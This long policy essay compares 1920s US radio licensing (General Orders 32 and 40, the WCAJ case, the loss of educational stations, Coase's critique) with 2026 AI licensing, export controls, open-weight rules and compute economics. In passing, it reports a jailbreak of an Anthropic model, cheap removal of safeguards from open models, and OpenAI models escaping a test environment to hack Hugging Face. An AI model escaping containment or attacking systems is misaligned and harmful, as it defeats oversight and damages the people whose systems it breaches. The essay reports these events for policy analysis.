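| Probation | 4 |
| Survival through a merger with another station | 5 |
| Loss of licence by decision of the commission | 26 |
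| Loss of licence because the owner did not respond | 32 |
| Surrender of licence | 4 |

Sixty-two stations, nearly a tenth of the national total, disappeared, 36 of them without the commission ever judging their programmes. We can't tell how many owners had already lost interest and how many could not afford a lawyer and a train journey to Washington. Few stations fought the commission's decisions afterwards. One in New Jersey appealed under the Act. Two small Chicago stations, cut from 500 to 100 watts, sued in federal court, which refused to block the cuts and held the law constitutional.

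General Order 32 removed some stations but left more than 600 others. Most of the damage to small broadcasters came from a different rule, which did not remove any stations.

### General Order 40 and the clear channels

The commission issued General Order 40 on 30 August 1928, and its new assignments took effect on 11 November. There were 96 broadcasting channels, six of them reserved for Canada. The order divided the other 90 into classes.

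| Channels | Intended use | Power limit |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Clear channels, eight for each zone | 25,000 watts, with up to 50,000 on trial |
| 35 | Regional channels, usually two or three stations on each | 1,000 watts |
| 5 | Stations in all five zones | 1,000 watts |
| 4 | Stations in two or more zones | 5,000 watts |
| 6 | Local stations in all five zones | about 100 watts |

A clear channel was one on which only a single station transmitted at night, so that people far away could hear it. When two distant stations used nearly the same frequency, listeners heard a steady whistle called a heterodyne, and in 1927 these whistles were spoiling reception across the countryside. Listeners far from cities therefore had reason to welcome clear channels. Engineers had recommended 50 of them, but the commission settled on 40 because so many stations already existed.

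After this, some frequencies were more useful than others. A clear-channel station could have 250 times the power of a local one, with no competitor on its frequency after dark. The commission expected excellent reception on 80 percent of the channels, but conceded that on the others listeners would hear whistles except close to each station. The magazine Radio Broadcast worked out that 125 regional stations could operate at once at night. Other stations had to share hours, go off the air at sunset or crowd onto the local channels. Commissioner Ira Robinson voted against the plan, partly because he thought some of the power assignments were excessive and wanted a limit of 10,000 watts.

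The commission said it chose stations for the best positions by their history, their popularity, the quality of their equipment and their record of obeying the rules. It denied favouring network stations. The criteria didn't mention networks, but they were easier for a wealthy owner to meet than for a college with a home-built transmitter. The commission also disapproved of big-city stations that played ordinary phonograph records, which were the cheapest way to fill an evening.

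The commission observed that many stations joined a network after receiving a good position. It saw the danger and tried to limit it with General Order 43, of September 1928, which would have stopped clear-channel stations less than 300 miles apart from carrying the same programme for more than an hour each evening. Listeners protested. Radio Service Bulletin's *General Orders of the Federal Radio Commission* (1928) shows that the commission then postponed the order five times and repealed it in December 1929, before it had taken effect. If the order had survived, the networks could hardly have gathered 50 of the 52 clear-channel stations, as they had by 1938.

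### WCAJ, 1927 to 1933

In its first two years, the commission moved Nebraska Wesleyan's station, WCAJ, three times. In June 1927 it put WCAJ on a frequency where the station interfered with a more powerful one in Oklahoma, and it declined to settle the dispute. In July it moved WCAJ to another frequency, which the station shared with another Nebraska station by dividing the hours. At night, WCAJ's signal clashed with that of General Electric's station in Schenectady, New York, and produced whistles. In November the commission limited WCAJ to daylight hours, and the university had to cancel two evening courses for adults that were two-thirds finished.

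Under General Order 40, WCAJ shared a frequency with WOW in Omaha, which received six-sevenths of the airtime. WOW belonged to the Woodmen of the World, a fraternal society that sold life insurance. In February 1930, WOW applied for the remaining seventh.

Jensen's side spent three days at a hearing in Washington that September, and the examiner recommended in favour of WOW. The university paid for a formal reply, and in May 1931 the commission overruled its examiner by four votes to one. According to Education by Radio's *Radio Commission Defends Nebraska* (1932), the commission found that WCAJ's programmes were varied, educational and about as good as WOW's. It also found that WOW already had a nearly complete service, while WCAJ would lose everything if WOW won. WOW appealed, and in February 1932 the court upheld the commission.

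Meanwhile, General Order 97 required transmitters to use their power more fully than older designs could. To comply at once, the university's station, WCAJ, asked to drop temporarily from 500 watts to 250. The commission then postponed the deadline, but the university could not withdraw its request and was licensed for only 250. It built a modern transmitter capable of 1,000 watts, and the commission let it use 500. When the university asked for the full 1,000, the commission refused because Nebraska had used up its quota. A station in such a state could grow only by asking for part of another station's allotment, and Jensen replied that he did not want to take anything from anybody.

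In May 1933 WOW applied again for all the time on the frequency. This time the university asked for a small part of WOW's allotment, but the commission rejected the request and ordered a hearing on whether WCAJ should keep its licence. Jensen complained in a letter to a commissioner that WOW always insisted on "taking its six-sevenths of the bed in the middle." In July the university sold the station to WOW rather than pay for another case, and WCAJ closed on 1 August. The commission then gave WOW full time with 1,000 watts, which put Nebraska over the quota that had been the reason for refusing WCAJ.

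These accounts come largely from the losing side. Frost relied on Jensen as well as on official files, and Tyler, who wrote *Educational Broadcasting Station Succumbs to Commercial Attack* (1933), was an officer of a committee that campaigned for educational radio. But the orders and dates are public record, and they reflect better on the commission than its critics suggested, since it ruled for the university in the one contest it decided. That victory did not last, because a rival could apply again whenever it liked. Each defence cost money, and a college that set its budget a year ahead could not easily pay for a hearing or a new transmitter at short notice.

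Another college, which had a 100-watt station, described a similar experience in Education by Radio's *Radio Channels for College Stations* (1931). After seven in the evening, hardly anyone five miles away could pick up the station, and a recent order had forced the college to spend money it did not have.

### Educational stations before and after the commission

This was common. Frost counted 202 broadcasting licences that the government granted to 168 schools, colleges and similar institutions between 1921 and 1936. By January 1937, the institutions no longer held 164 of them. Adding up his yearly figures gives the number in force at the end of each period.

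| Period | Licences granted | Licences lost | In force at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921–1926 | 186 | 94 | 92 |
| 1927–1930 | 11 | 53 | 50 |
| 1931–1936 | 5 | 17 | 38 |

More than half of the losses came before the commission existed, and the worst year was 1925, with 37. Most of these early stations were experiments. An engineering department built a transmitter, found that programmes took work every week, and let the licence lapse. Fifty of the 164 lost licences lasted less than a year. A few losses were only on paper, because an institution that rebuilt its station might receive a new licence.

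The commission therefore cannot be blamed for the whole decline. But before 1927 new educational stations replaced the ones that closed, and their number stayed between 88 and 102 from the end of 1923 to the end of 1927. It then fell by almost half in three years. Most of that drop came in 1928 and 1929, too early for the Depression to explain it. Between 1927 and 1934 the total number of stations fell by about a seventh, according to figures Scott reproduces, while the number of educational licences fell by more than half. Educational stations made up roughly half of the net loss.

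Even a good frequency assignment did not guarantee that a college could keep running its station. The Alabama Polytechnic Institute and the New Mexico state agricultural college each shared a clear channel with one other station, and New Mexico's station had permission for 20,000 watts. Both colleges ran short of money and leased their stations to private operators, Alabama in 1932 and New Mexico under a contract signed in 1931. P. O. Davis, who had run the Alabama station, concluded that a state college should supply programmes to other people's stations instead of operating its own. Antioch College in Ohio gave up its station in 1927 because it had a small audience, had no money for performers, and could not afford the equipment that the commission required.

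Histories of the period often include a much more dramatic contrast. In 1926 only 4.3 percent of stations were "commercial broadcasters", and by 1934 nonprofit stations had 2 percent of air time, according to the Benton Institute's *From AM radio to satellite TV*, which summarises an essay by a lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission. These figures do not show that commercial radio grew from 4 percent to 98, because the first is a share of stations and the second is a share of hours. A nonprofit station that could broadcast for only a few hours a week counts fully in the first and hardly at all in the second.

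The summary also leaves "commercial" undefined. By Scott's breakdown, businesses owned about half the stations of 1922, so the 4.3 percent can't mean all business-owned stations. It probably means stations whose business was broadcasting. A station that a department store ran to attract customers would then count as non-commercial. WOW might too, since its owner used it to promote insurance and, by its own accounts, it lost nearly $14,000 in 1929. The claim that colleges, civic organisations and unions ran most stations in 1926 is also doubtful. Frost's 92 educational licences were about one in eight of the stations on the air that winter, and he counted automobile schools and a school of chiropractic as educational.

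Educational institutions' share of station licences fell from about 13 percent at the start of 1927 to 7 percent at the end of 1934. Their share of listening time fell further, because many of the surviving stations had poor frequencies and short hours. The surviving station at the Agricultural and Mechanical College of Texas, for example, broadcast for six and a half hours a week in 1937.

### What the amateurs kept

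The amateurs, the first people the law restricted, did better than the colleges. Their numbers kept growing under the 1912 Act, and some outperformed commercial stations that had cost thousands of dollars, using home-made equipment that often cost less than $100.

After the war, amateurs found that the short waves, which had been thought worthless, were useful. By 1928 companies were competing for short-wave channels to carry messages across the oceans, and the Federal Radio Commission was holding hearings on who should have them. Amateurs could easily have lost their place, but an international convention of 1927, in force from January 1929, recognised amateur radio as a service and assigned it its own bands. The commission's first order, issued on the day it first met, had extended all amateur licences until further notice, and its *Rules and Regulations* (1932) exempted amateurs from the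 construction permits that broadcasters needed.

Amateurs also posed no threat to anyone who wanted to broadcast, because they used other frequencies and had been unable to compete for an audience since 1922. In 1934, as in 1912, a person with a home-built transmitter could go on the air and reach anyone with a suitable receiver. But playing music for the neighbours now required a broadcasting licence, and the commission had hardly any to give.

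## Whether governments can license AI models that anyone can copy

Congress required American radio stations to have licences. It had passed no such law for AI when, in June 2026, the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to force two of the most capable models off the market. Their developer could withdraw them within hours because they were closed. No developer can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, which limits how far licensing could restrict open AI.

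### The order, the letter and the staged release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was unusually good at hacking. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI". The Food and Drug Administration must approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it.

The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was milder. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner received the model. Section 3(c) stated that nothing in the section authorised a mandatory licence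 or permit for developing, publishing or releasing a model.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that the company now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or its sister model Fable 5, wherever that person was and even if Anthropic employed them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

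The two sides gave different reasons for the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a narrow "jailbreak", or way around a model's safeguards, that involved asking Fable to read some software and fix its flaws. According to the company, other public models could find the same flaws. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The letter gave no technical details, so outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth.

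The legal basis was new. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguished three things that an export control on a model might cover: its weights, its outputs and remote use of it. Weights fit the law best, but a closed model's weights never leave the company's servers, so controlling them would affect only foreign employees. Dangerous outputs, such as attack code, might count as controlled technology. It was far from clear that remote use counted as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of software as outside its powers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend those powers, which suggests that they did not already cover remote use.

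One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. Zenith won with much the same argument in 1926.

Access came back in stages. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that on 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex to his letter. These were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed blocked until 30 June, when the department lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the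 right to reimpose the controls.

OpenAI had planned a general launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, saying the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not quite what the company thought optimal. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. In early August it reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, but declined to publish it.

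### Whether developers now need permission

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to a licence, though none does alone. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who receives it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed to wait two weeks after the government had shut down its main rival's best models, and Conner doubts that a company in that position can volunteer freely. He also fears favouritism, since the administration could approve one company's model and hold back another's without explaining either decision. The Defense Department was already fighting Anthropic in court over the department's decision to label the company a supply chain risk.

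The administration's denial, in section 3(c) of the order, only prevents anyone from using that section as authority for a licence. It does not affect the export laws, so the Commerce Department could demand a licence ten days later without breaching it. A developer that ignores the voluntary programme breaks no rule, but it has no assurance that the department will leave it alone.

Some evidence suggests the controls were a one-off. They lasted 18 days and applied to one company, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar capabilities. Sacks presented the letter as a last resort. Still, in June and July 2026 two leading American laboratories could not sell their newest models to the public until officials agreed, which amounts to de facto licensing. The August framework is secret, so it is hard to judge whether the practice has continued.

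So far this has burdened large companies more than small ones, whereas the radio commission's rules were hardest on small broadcasters. A test of hacking skill does not affect developers whose models are weak, but it would be a serious obstacle to any American developer that wanted to publish the weights of a strong one. The government's two tools, early access for selected partners and the threat to reimpose controls, work only while the developer keeps the weights private. Officials would therefore have to get the decision to allow publication right the first time, and would probably be stricter as a result.

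Open models may already be near the level where this matters. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) investigators, working with the House committee on China, cite an American laboratory's September finding that the newest open-weight model from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) could build complete hacking tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The chairmen conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in security, though five months is close to the lag that earlier tests found.

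### Thresholds and exemptions in California, Europe and Congress

Other rules aimed at AI developers set thresholds to exempt small ones. The usual measure is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and a reasonable guess is that a real run achieves 40 percent of that. The table shows how many chips would reach each threshold in 100 days at that rate.

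| Training operations | What the threshold triggers | H100 chips for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | European Union: the model probably counts as general-purpose | 29 |
| 10²⁵ | European Union: the model is presumed to carry systemic risk | 2,900 |
| 10²⁶ | California: the developer counts as a frontier developer | 29,000 |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law has no exemption for open weights, and publishing them counts as releasing the model. It doesn't require anyone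 to get the state's approval, and a university or start-up that trains models on a few hundred chips is well below the threshold for a frontier developer.

New York also has a law on frontier models. In June 2026, a bipartisan draft in Congress would have temporarily suspended some state AI laws in favour of a federal framework, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of open models from writing the technical documentation that other developers owe to regulators and customers, provided they publish the weights, architecture and instructions for use under free and open terms. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 deny the exemption to developers that charge for the model, forbid commercial use or cap the number of users. Some Chinese developers have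 begun to require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so their models would probably not qualify.

The exemption also does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations unless the developer can show otherwise. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks, secure them and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

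An exemption gives developers a reason to open their models just far enough to qualify. Suppose a regulator scores openness from 0 to 1, exempts every model that scores at least *t*, and imposes a cost *p* on the rest. A developer would earn the most, π(*x*), at some openness *x* below the threshold. It will open the model further only if the profit it gives up is no larger than the cost it avoids:

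$$\pi(x) - \pi(t) \le p$$

Suppose a developer would earn 100 by staying closed and 80 by opening its model just enough to reach the threshold for the exemption. It opens the model if not qualifying would cost it 20 or more. Partial openness would reduce its profit without winning the exemption, so developers choose either the level of openness they would have chosen anyway or exactly the threshold. Raising the threshold can therefore backfire. If meeting the higher threshold would cut this developer's profit to 70, a cost of 20 for not qualifying is no longer enough, and it goes back to being closed.

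A game-theoretic model from 2025 adds a second company, which adapts the first company's general model to a specialised task. The regulator again chooses both the definition of openness and the penalty. In this game, the general model's quality before adaptation determines whether changing the penalty or the definition affects the developer's decision more. Nobody has yet tested this result against European developers' choices.

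Congress has several bills of its own. In late August, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) was waiting for a committee to debate and amend it, and Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for the committee to do so in September. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that he also wanted to add rules on containing models during tests. In July, OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face.

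On 23 July, House members introduced a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Such a power would work on a hosted model, as it did in June, but once a model's weights are published, it could stop only further official downloads.

### Proposals aimed at Chinese open weights

Most leading open-weight models come from China, so American proposals on open weights are mostly about Chinese companies. The main accusation is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing this to American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions were "on the table", as was the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that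 Americans may not supply without a licence.

Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to add Chinese AI companies to the list. He opposed an outright ban on foreign open models because American companies had good reasons to use them. After the July attack, Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with closed models, but their safeguards blocked the hacking material it needed to examine. It instead ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, without sending sensitive data to anyone.

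*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the administration had not listed any company over distillation by mid-October. In Congress, H.R. 10670, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would require the Defense Department to prohibit models from ten named Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. It would also cover "derivative models", which are those substantially derived from a banned model by further training, distillation, compression or merging. The full House and a Senate committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), but section 1651 was not yet law.

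In November, officials were considering a rule that would make American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they used, according to a Reuters story that The Jerusalem Post ran as *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The rule would discourage use without banning it, and according to the report, the government had not so far restricted or punished Chinese AI companies. Two days later, the House committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They also wanted a programme to build American open-weight models.

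China may restrict open-weight models before the United States does. Uren reported in July that the Chinese government was considering export limits on them, and the House committees cited reports in November that it might restrict foreign access to the most advanced ones. Uren argues that officials who value control will not want Chinese companies to publish ever better hacking tools. Few companies elsewhere publish models of this quality, so such limits would probably reduce the supply of new open weights more than any of the American proposals would.

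At the start of December 2026, Americans could still legally download and run Chinese open-weight models. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, asked lawmakers to preserve that access, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026).

### What a licence could reach

A radio station cannot operate in secret for long, because anyone in range can hear it and an inspector with a directional aerial can trace its signal. It also has to keep transmitting, so a government that misses it at first can still punish it later. Running a downloaded model sends out no signal, so how much a government can see depends on the stage the model has reached.

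| Stage | What gives it away | Rules or proposals at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| Training a large model | Thousands of chips, whose owner knows the tenant | Thresholds in California and Europe |
| Publishing the weights | A public download page with the developer's name | European duties for general-purpose models |
| Copying or altering the weights | Very little | The Senate's clause on derivative models |
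| Running a copy privately | Nothing, unless the user reveals it | None |
| Selling access to a copy | Advertisements, prices and customers | Liability for hosting Chinese models |
| Using a copy inside a company | Contracts, audits and staff | Disclosure and purchasing rules |

Training is the easiest stage to control. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs thousands of chips for months, and the government can require the owner of those chips to disclose what it knows. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that a Commerce Department rule of November 2026 requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China and some other countries to identify their end users. The developer is also easy to find at publication, because it wants people to know whose model it is.

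Once a developer publishes a model, regulators have thousands of possible targets instead of one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, notes that nobody can recall them and that users can get around their built-in safeguards. The House committees put the cost of stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's model at a few thousand dollars in computing power. They also compared the problem with removing Huawei's equipment from American telephone networks, for which Congress had to create a $5 billion programme. Telephone equipment stays where it was installed, but an altered model can be renamed and built into another product whose buyer does not know where the model came from.

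The derivative-models clause has this problem. The Defense Department can ask a contractor what its software is built on, but the contractor may not know, and there is no agreed test for how much of one model's training makes another "substantially derived" from it. Companies are still much easier to check than individuals. The House committees asked Airbnb and DoorDash for documents and learned which models they used. Airbnb answered that it used only a few Chinese models and ran them through American providers.

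*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The table suggests that a determined licensing system could stop American developers from publishing strong new models and push existing ones out of large companies and commercial hosting. It could not stop a hobbyist or a criminal from running a copy. In late September and early October 2026, attackers breached several large South Korean financial institutions, reportedly with an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

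Licensing could therefore consolidate the commercial market without eliminating open models, roughly as it did in radio, where amateurs kept transmitting after 1922 but lost the right to broadcast. Unlike those amateurs, users of open models have a foreign supplier. If only the United States licensed publication, new weights would keep arriving from China, and American open developers would lose the most.

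### Whether weights are speech

The US First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to require permission before someone speaks. If publishing a model's weights is speech, courts might strike down a requirement to get a licence for it.

The closest precedent concerns encryption software, which the government also treated as an export. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but left the government room to regulate what the code does. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights differ from source code, which people read, because they are billions of numbers that work mainly as instructions to a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the amendment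 probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

Other First Amendment arguments start from what models produce. An essay in Lawfare, an online legal magazine, argues that language models are made from expression and are models of expression, so courts should give them the strongest protection. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, relies on the public's right to receive ideas from any source and on developers' right to make editorial choices when they select training data and set a model's limits. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, also in Lawfare, replies that a chatbot may give an opinion that neither its maker nor its user holds, which makes the opinion hard to call a message from one person to another. The article still accepts that some AI laws could be unconstitutional.

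Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) point out in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that laws forcing developers to disclose information may also conflict with the First Amendment, even if they require no licence, and that California is an early test.

The legal argument for licensing radio gives little support for licensing open AI models. In *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court accepted licensing of broadcasters because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted to broadcast. Model weights are not scarce in this way, since one person's copy takes nothing away from another's. A government that wanted to license them would have to argue that they are dangerous, as it does for aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants.

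Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the First Amendment status of weights unsettled and recommends building speech protections into any licensing system regardless. The Supreme Court required such protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), where it held that a censor must decide quickly and must go to court and prove its case if it wants to stop a film. The Commerce Department's approach in June had neither feature. Lutnick's second letter left the remaining restrictions in force "until further notice", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, and a customer, not the department, had to go to court.

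## Scarce airwaves and scarce computing power

The computing power needed to train AI models is scarce, as frequencies were in early radio, though the model weights themselves are not. Only a few companies have enough computing power to train the strongest models. If this limits the number of AI developers as frequencies limited the number of stations, open AI could narrow to a few developers without any licensing law.

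### Why two stations could not share a channel

A radio receiver selects signals by frequency, so it cannot separate two that arrive on the same one. When two stations of similar strength used one channel at the same time, listeners between them heard a jumble. Signals on slightly different frequencies, such as 1,000 cycles per second apart, produce a steady tone at the difference between them, the kind of whistle that spoiled rural reception in 1927.

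Neighbouring channels also needed space between them. A station that transmits sounds of up to 5,000 cycles per second spreads its signal that far on either side of its frequency, so American channels were 10,000 cycles apart. The broadcast band ran from 550,000 to 1,500,000 cycles, which left room for the 96 channels that the Federal Radio Commission divided up in 1928.

That number depended partly on the equipment of the time. Essential Scholars (2023), in a guide to the economist Ronald Coase, points out that new technologies have repeatedly changed the interference problem by making room for more communication but also creating new demand and conflicts. Still, no amount of money could have added a hundred channels to the radios Americans owned in 1928.

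### Coase's answer to the scarcity argument

Justice Felix Frankfurter, in the Supreme Court's 1943 opinion accepting radio licensing, described a "fixed natural limitation" on the number of stations and compared radio regulation to traffic control. Coase (1959), in *The Federal Communications Commission*, rejected this reasoning. As Moss and Fein explain, he began from the fact that almost every resource in an economy is limited. Land and steel are scarce too, but prices usually determine who uses them, without an official judging which applicant deserves them most.

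Interference is not unique to radio. Someone growing wheat on a field and someone parking cars there would also interfere with each other. The law prevents this by giving one person an exclusive right to the field, which that person can sell. Coase proposed treating frequencies the same way. The government would still define the rights and the courts would still enforce them, but buyers would bid for them.

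American courts began moving this way before the Radio Act. In *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station* (1926), a judge ordered a station that had changed its frequency to stay at least 50 kilocycles from an older station's channel. Thomas Hazlett later argued that Congress knew about this option and rejected it out of self-interest. Experts and officials ridiculed Coase's idea of auctions, and the Federal Communications Commission did not start selling licences until July 1994.

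Property rights would have changed the fate of some small stations. Nebraska Wesleyan University, for example, would have owned WCAJ's seventh of the airtime on its frequency. WOW would have had to offer to buy it instead of repeatedly applying to the commission. The university might still have sold, but only on terms it accepted.

Prices would probably not have kept radio decentralised, though. The networks and the big city stations had the most money, so an auction in 1928 might have given them the clear channels even sooner. Coase's argument was about waste, and a market can put every channel to its most profitable use while very few people own them. Moss and Fein think legislators feared such concentrated ownership. In their account, licensing required both a shortage of frequencies and the political power of broadcasting. Newspapers had political power too, but there was no obvious limit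 on how many people could start one.

### Channels, chips and weights

AI depends on two resources that differ from a radio channel in different ways.

| | Radio channel | Compute | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use by two parties at once | Spoils the channel for both | Impossible on the same chip at full speed, but users can take turns or divide a data centre | Possible for any number of people |
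| Growth in supply | Slow, through better equipment and new bands | Fast, as factories make more chips | Copies cost almost nothing, but a new model needs compute |
| Who gets it | Whoever the government licensed | Whoever pays the owner | Whoever downloads a published file |

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Newer chips also run models more efficiently. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

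Two researchers at Epoch AI estimated in mid-2026 that the number of tokens the world could process was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. They acknowledged that the two figures are hard to compare, but if both are roughly right, compute is getting scarcer even as supply grows.

A shortage of chips works differently from a shortage of radio channels. The Federal Radio Commission gave frequencies away, so applicants for scarce channels had to make their case in Washington. A chip shortage raises the rent on chips, which pays for more factories and data centres. Until those are built, the customers with the most money get the chips.

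Anyone can copy published weights, but running them takes scarce computing power. In July 2026 Anthropic called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good that costs nothing beyond the compute needed to run them. A small model may need only a laptop, but the largest need a rack of expensive chips, so a free copy is of little use to someone who can't rent or buy the hardware. Users who can are unlikely to depend on a single seller, since many hosts offer the same open models.

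Computing power therefore doesn't put a fixed limit on the number of developers the way the broadcast band did on the number of stations. It could still keep the number of developers small if the cost of competing rises along with the rewards.

### How many firms a market can hold

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton uses sunk costs to explain why some industries stay concentrated however large their markets grow. Sunk costs are the money a firm can't recover if it leaves the industry.

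Suppose that buyers spend a total of *S* on a product each year and that *N* identical firms supply it. Each firm chooses how much to produce, taking its rivals' output as given. In the simplest version of this model, each firm has sales of *S*/*N* and keeps a fraction 1/*N* of them after paying to make the goods. An extra competitor hurts the others twice, because it takes some of their sales and also pushes down the price:

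$$\text{profit per firm} = \frac{S}{N} \times \frac{1}{N} = \frac{S}{N^2}$$

Each firm also has to pay a fixed cost *F*, whatever it sells. New firms keep entering as long as the profit exceeds this cost, and they stop when the two are equal:

$$\frac{S}{N^2} = F \quad\text{so}\quad N = \sqrt{\frac{S}{F}}$$

With a market size *S* of 100 and a fixed cost *F* of 1, the market holds ten firms. Each sells 10 and keeps a tenth of that, which just covers its fixed cost. If the market grows to 400 and the fixed cost stays at 1, the market holds 20 firms. The number of firms only doubles while the market quadruples, because stronger competition leaves each firm a thinner margin. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index falls from 1,000 to 500.

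Now suppose firms can attract customers by spending more on research or advertising. A bigger market makes a bigger budget worthwhile, and when one firm raises its spending, the others have to follow or lose customers. If the fixed cost rises to 4 as the market quadruples to 400, the number of firms stays at ten and the market is no less concentrated.

Sutton tested the idea on twenty food and drink industries in six countries. Larger markets tended to be less concentrated where firms advertised little, but even the largest markets stayed fairly concentrated where firms advertised heavily. Escalation works when extra spending wins buyers from the whole market. It works much less well when buyers want different things, because a firm that outspends its rivals then wins only the customers who care about what it has improved.

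### What it costs to stay at the frontier

A single training run costs less than the sums in the news suggest. If an H100 chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as assumed in the earlier comparison of legal thresholds, and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, one of 10²⁶ about $140 million and one of 10²⁷ about $1.4 billion. These estimates are consistent with what Anthropic told the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The company added that future models would be much bigger. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate that a run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 chips.

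Many companies could afford a $140 million final training run. But most of the laboratories' compute spending goes to the experiments that come before it, in which researchers train smaller models to learn which ideas work, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Even MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers with modest budgets, spend much more on experiments than on final runs. A newcomer has to pay for failed experiments as well as the model it releases.

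Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. A run of 10²⁶ operations would cost less than 2 percent of what Anthropic now spends on compute in a quarter. That spending also covers running Claude for customers, a cost that rises with sales, so only part of it belongs in *F*. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expense and $16.286 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

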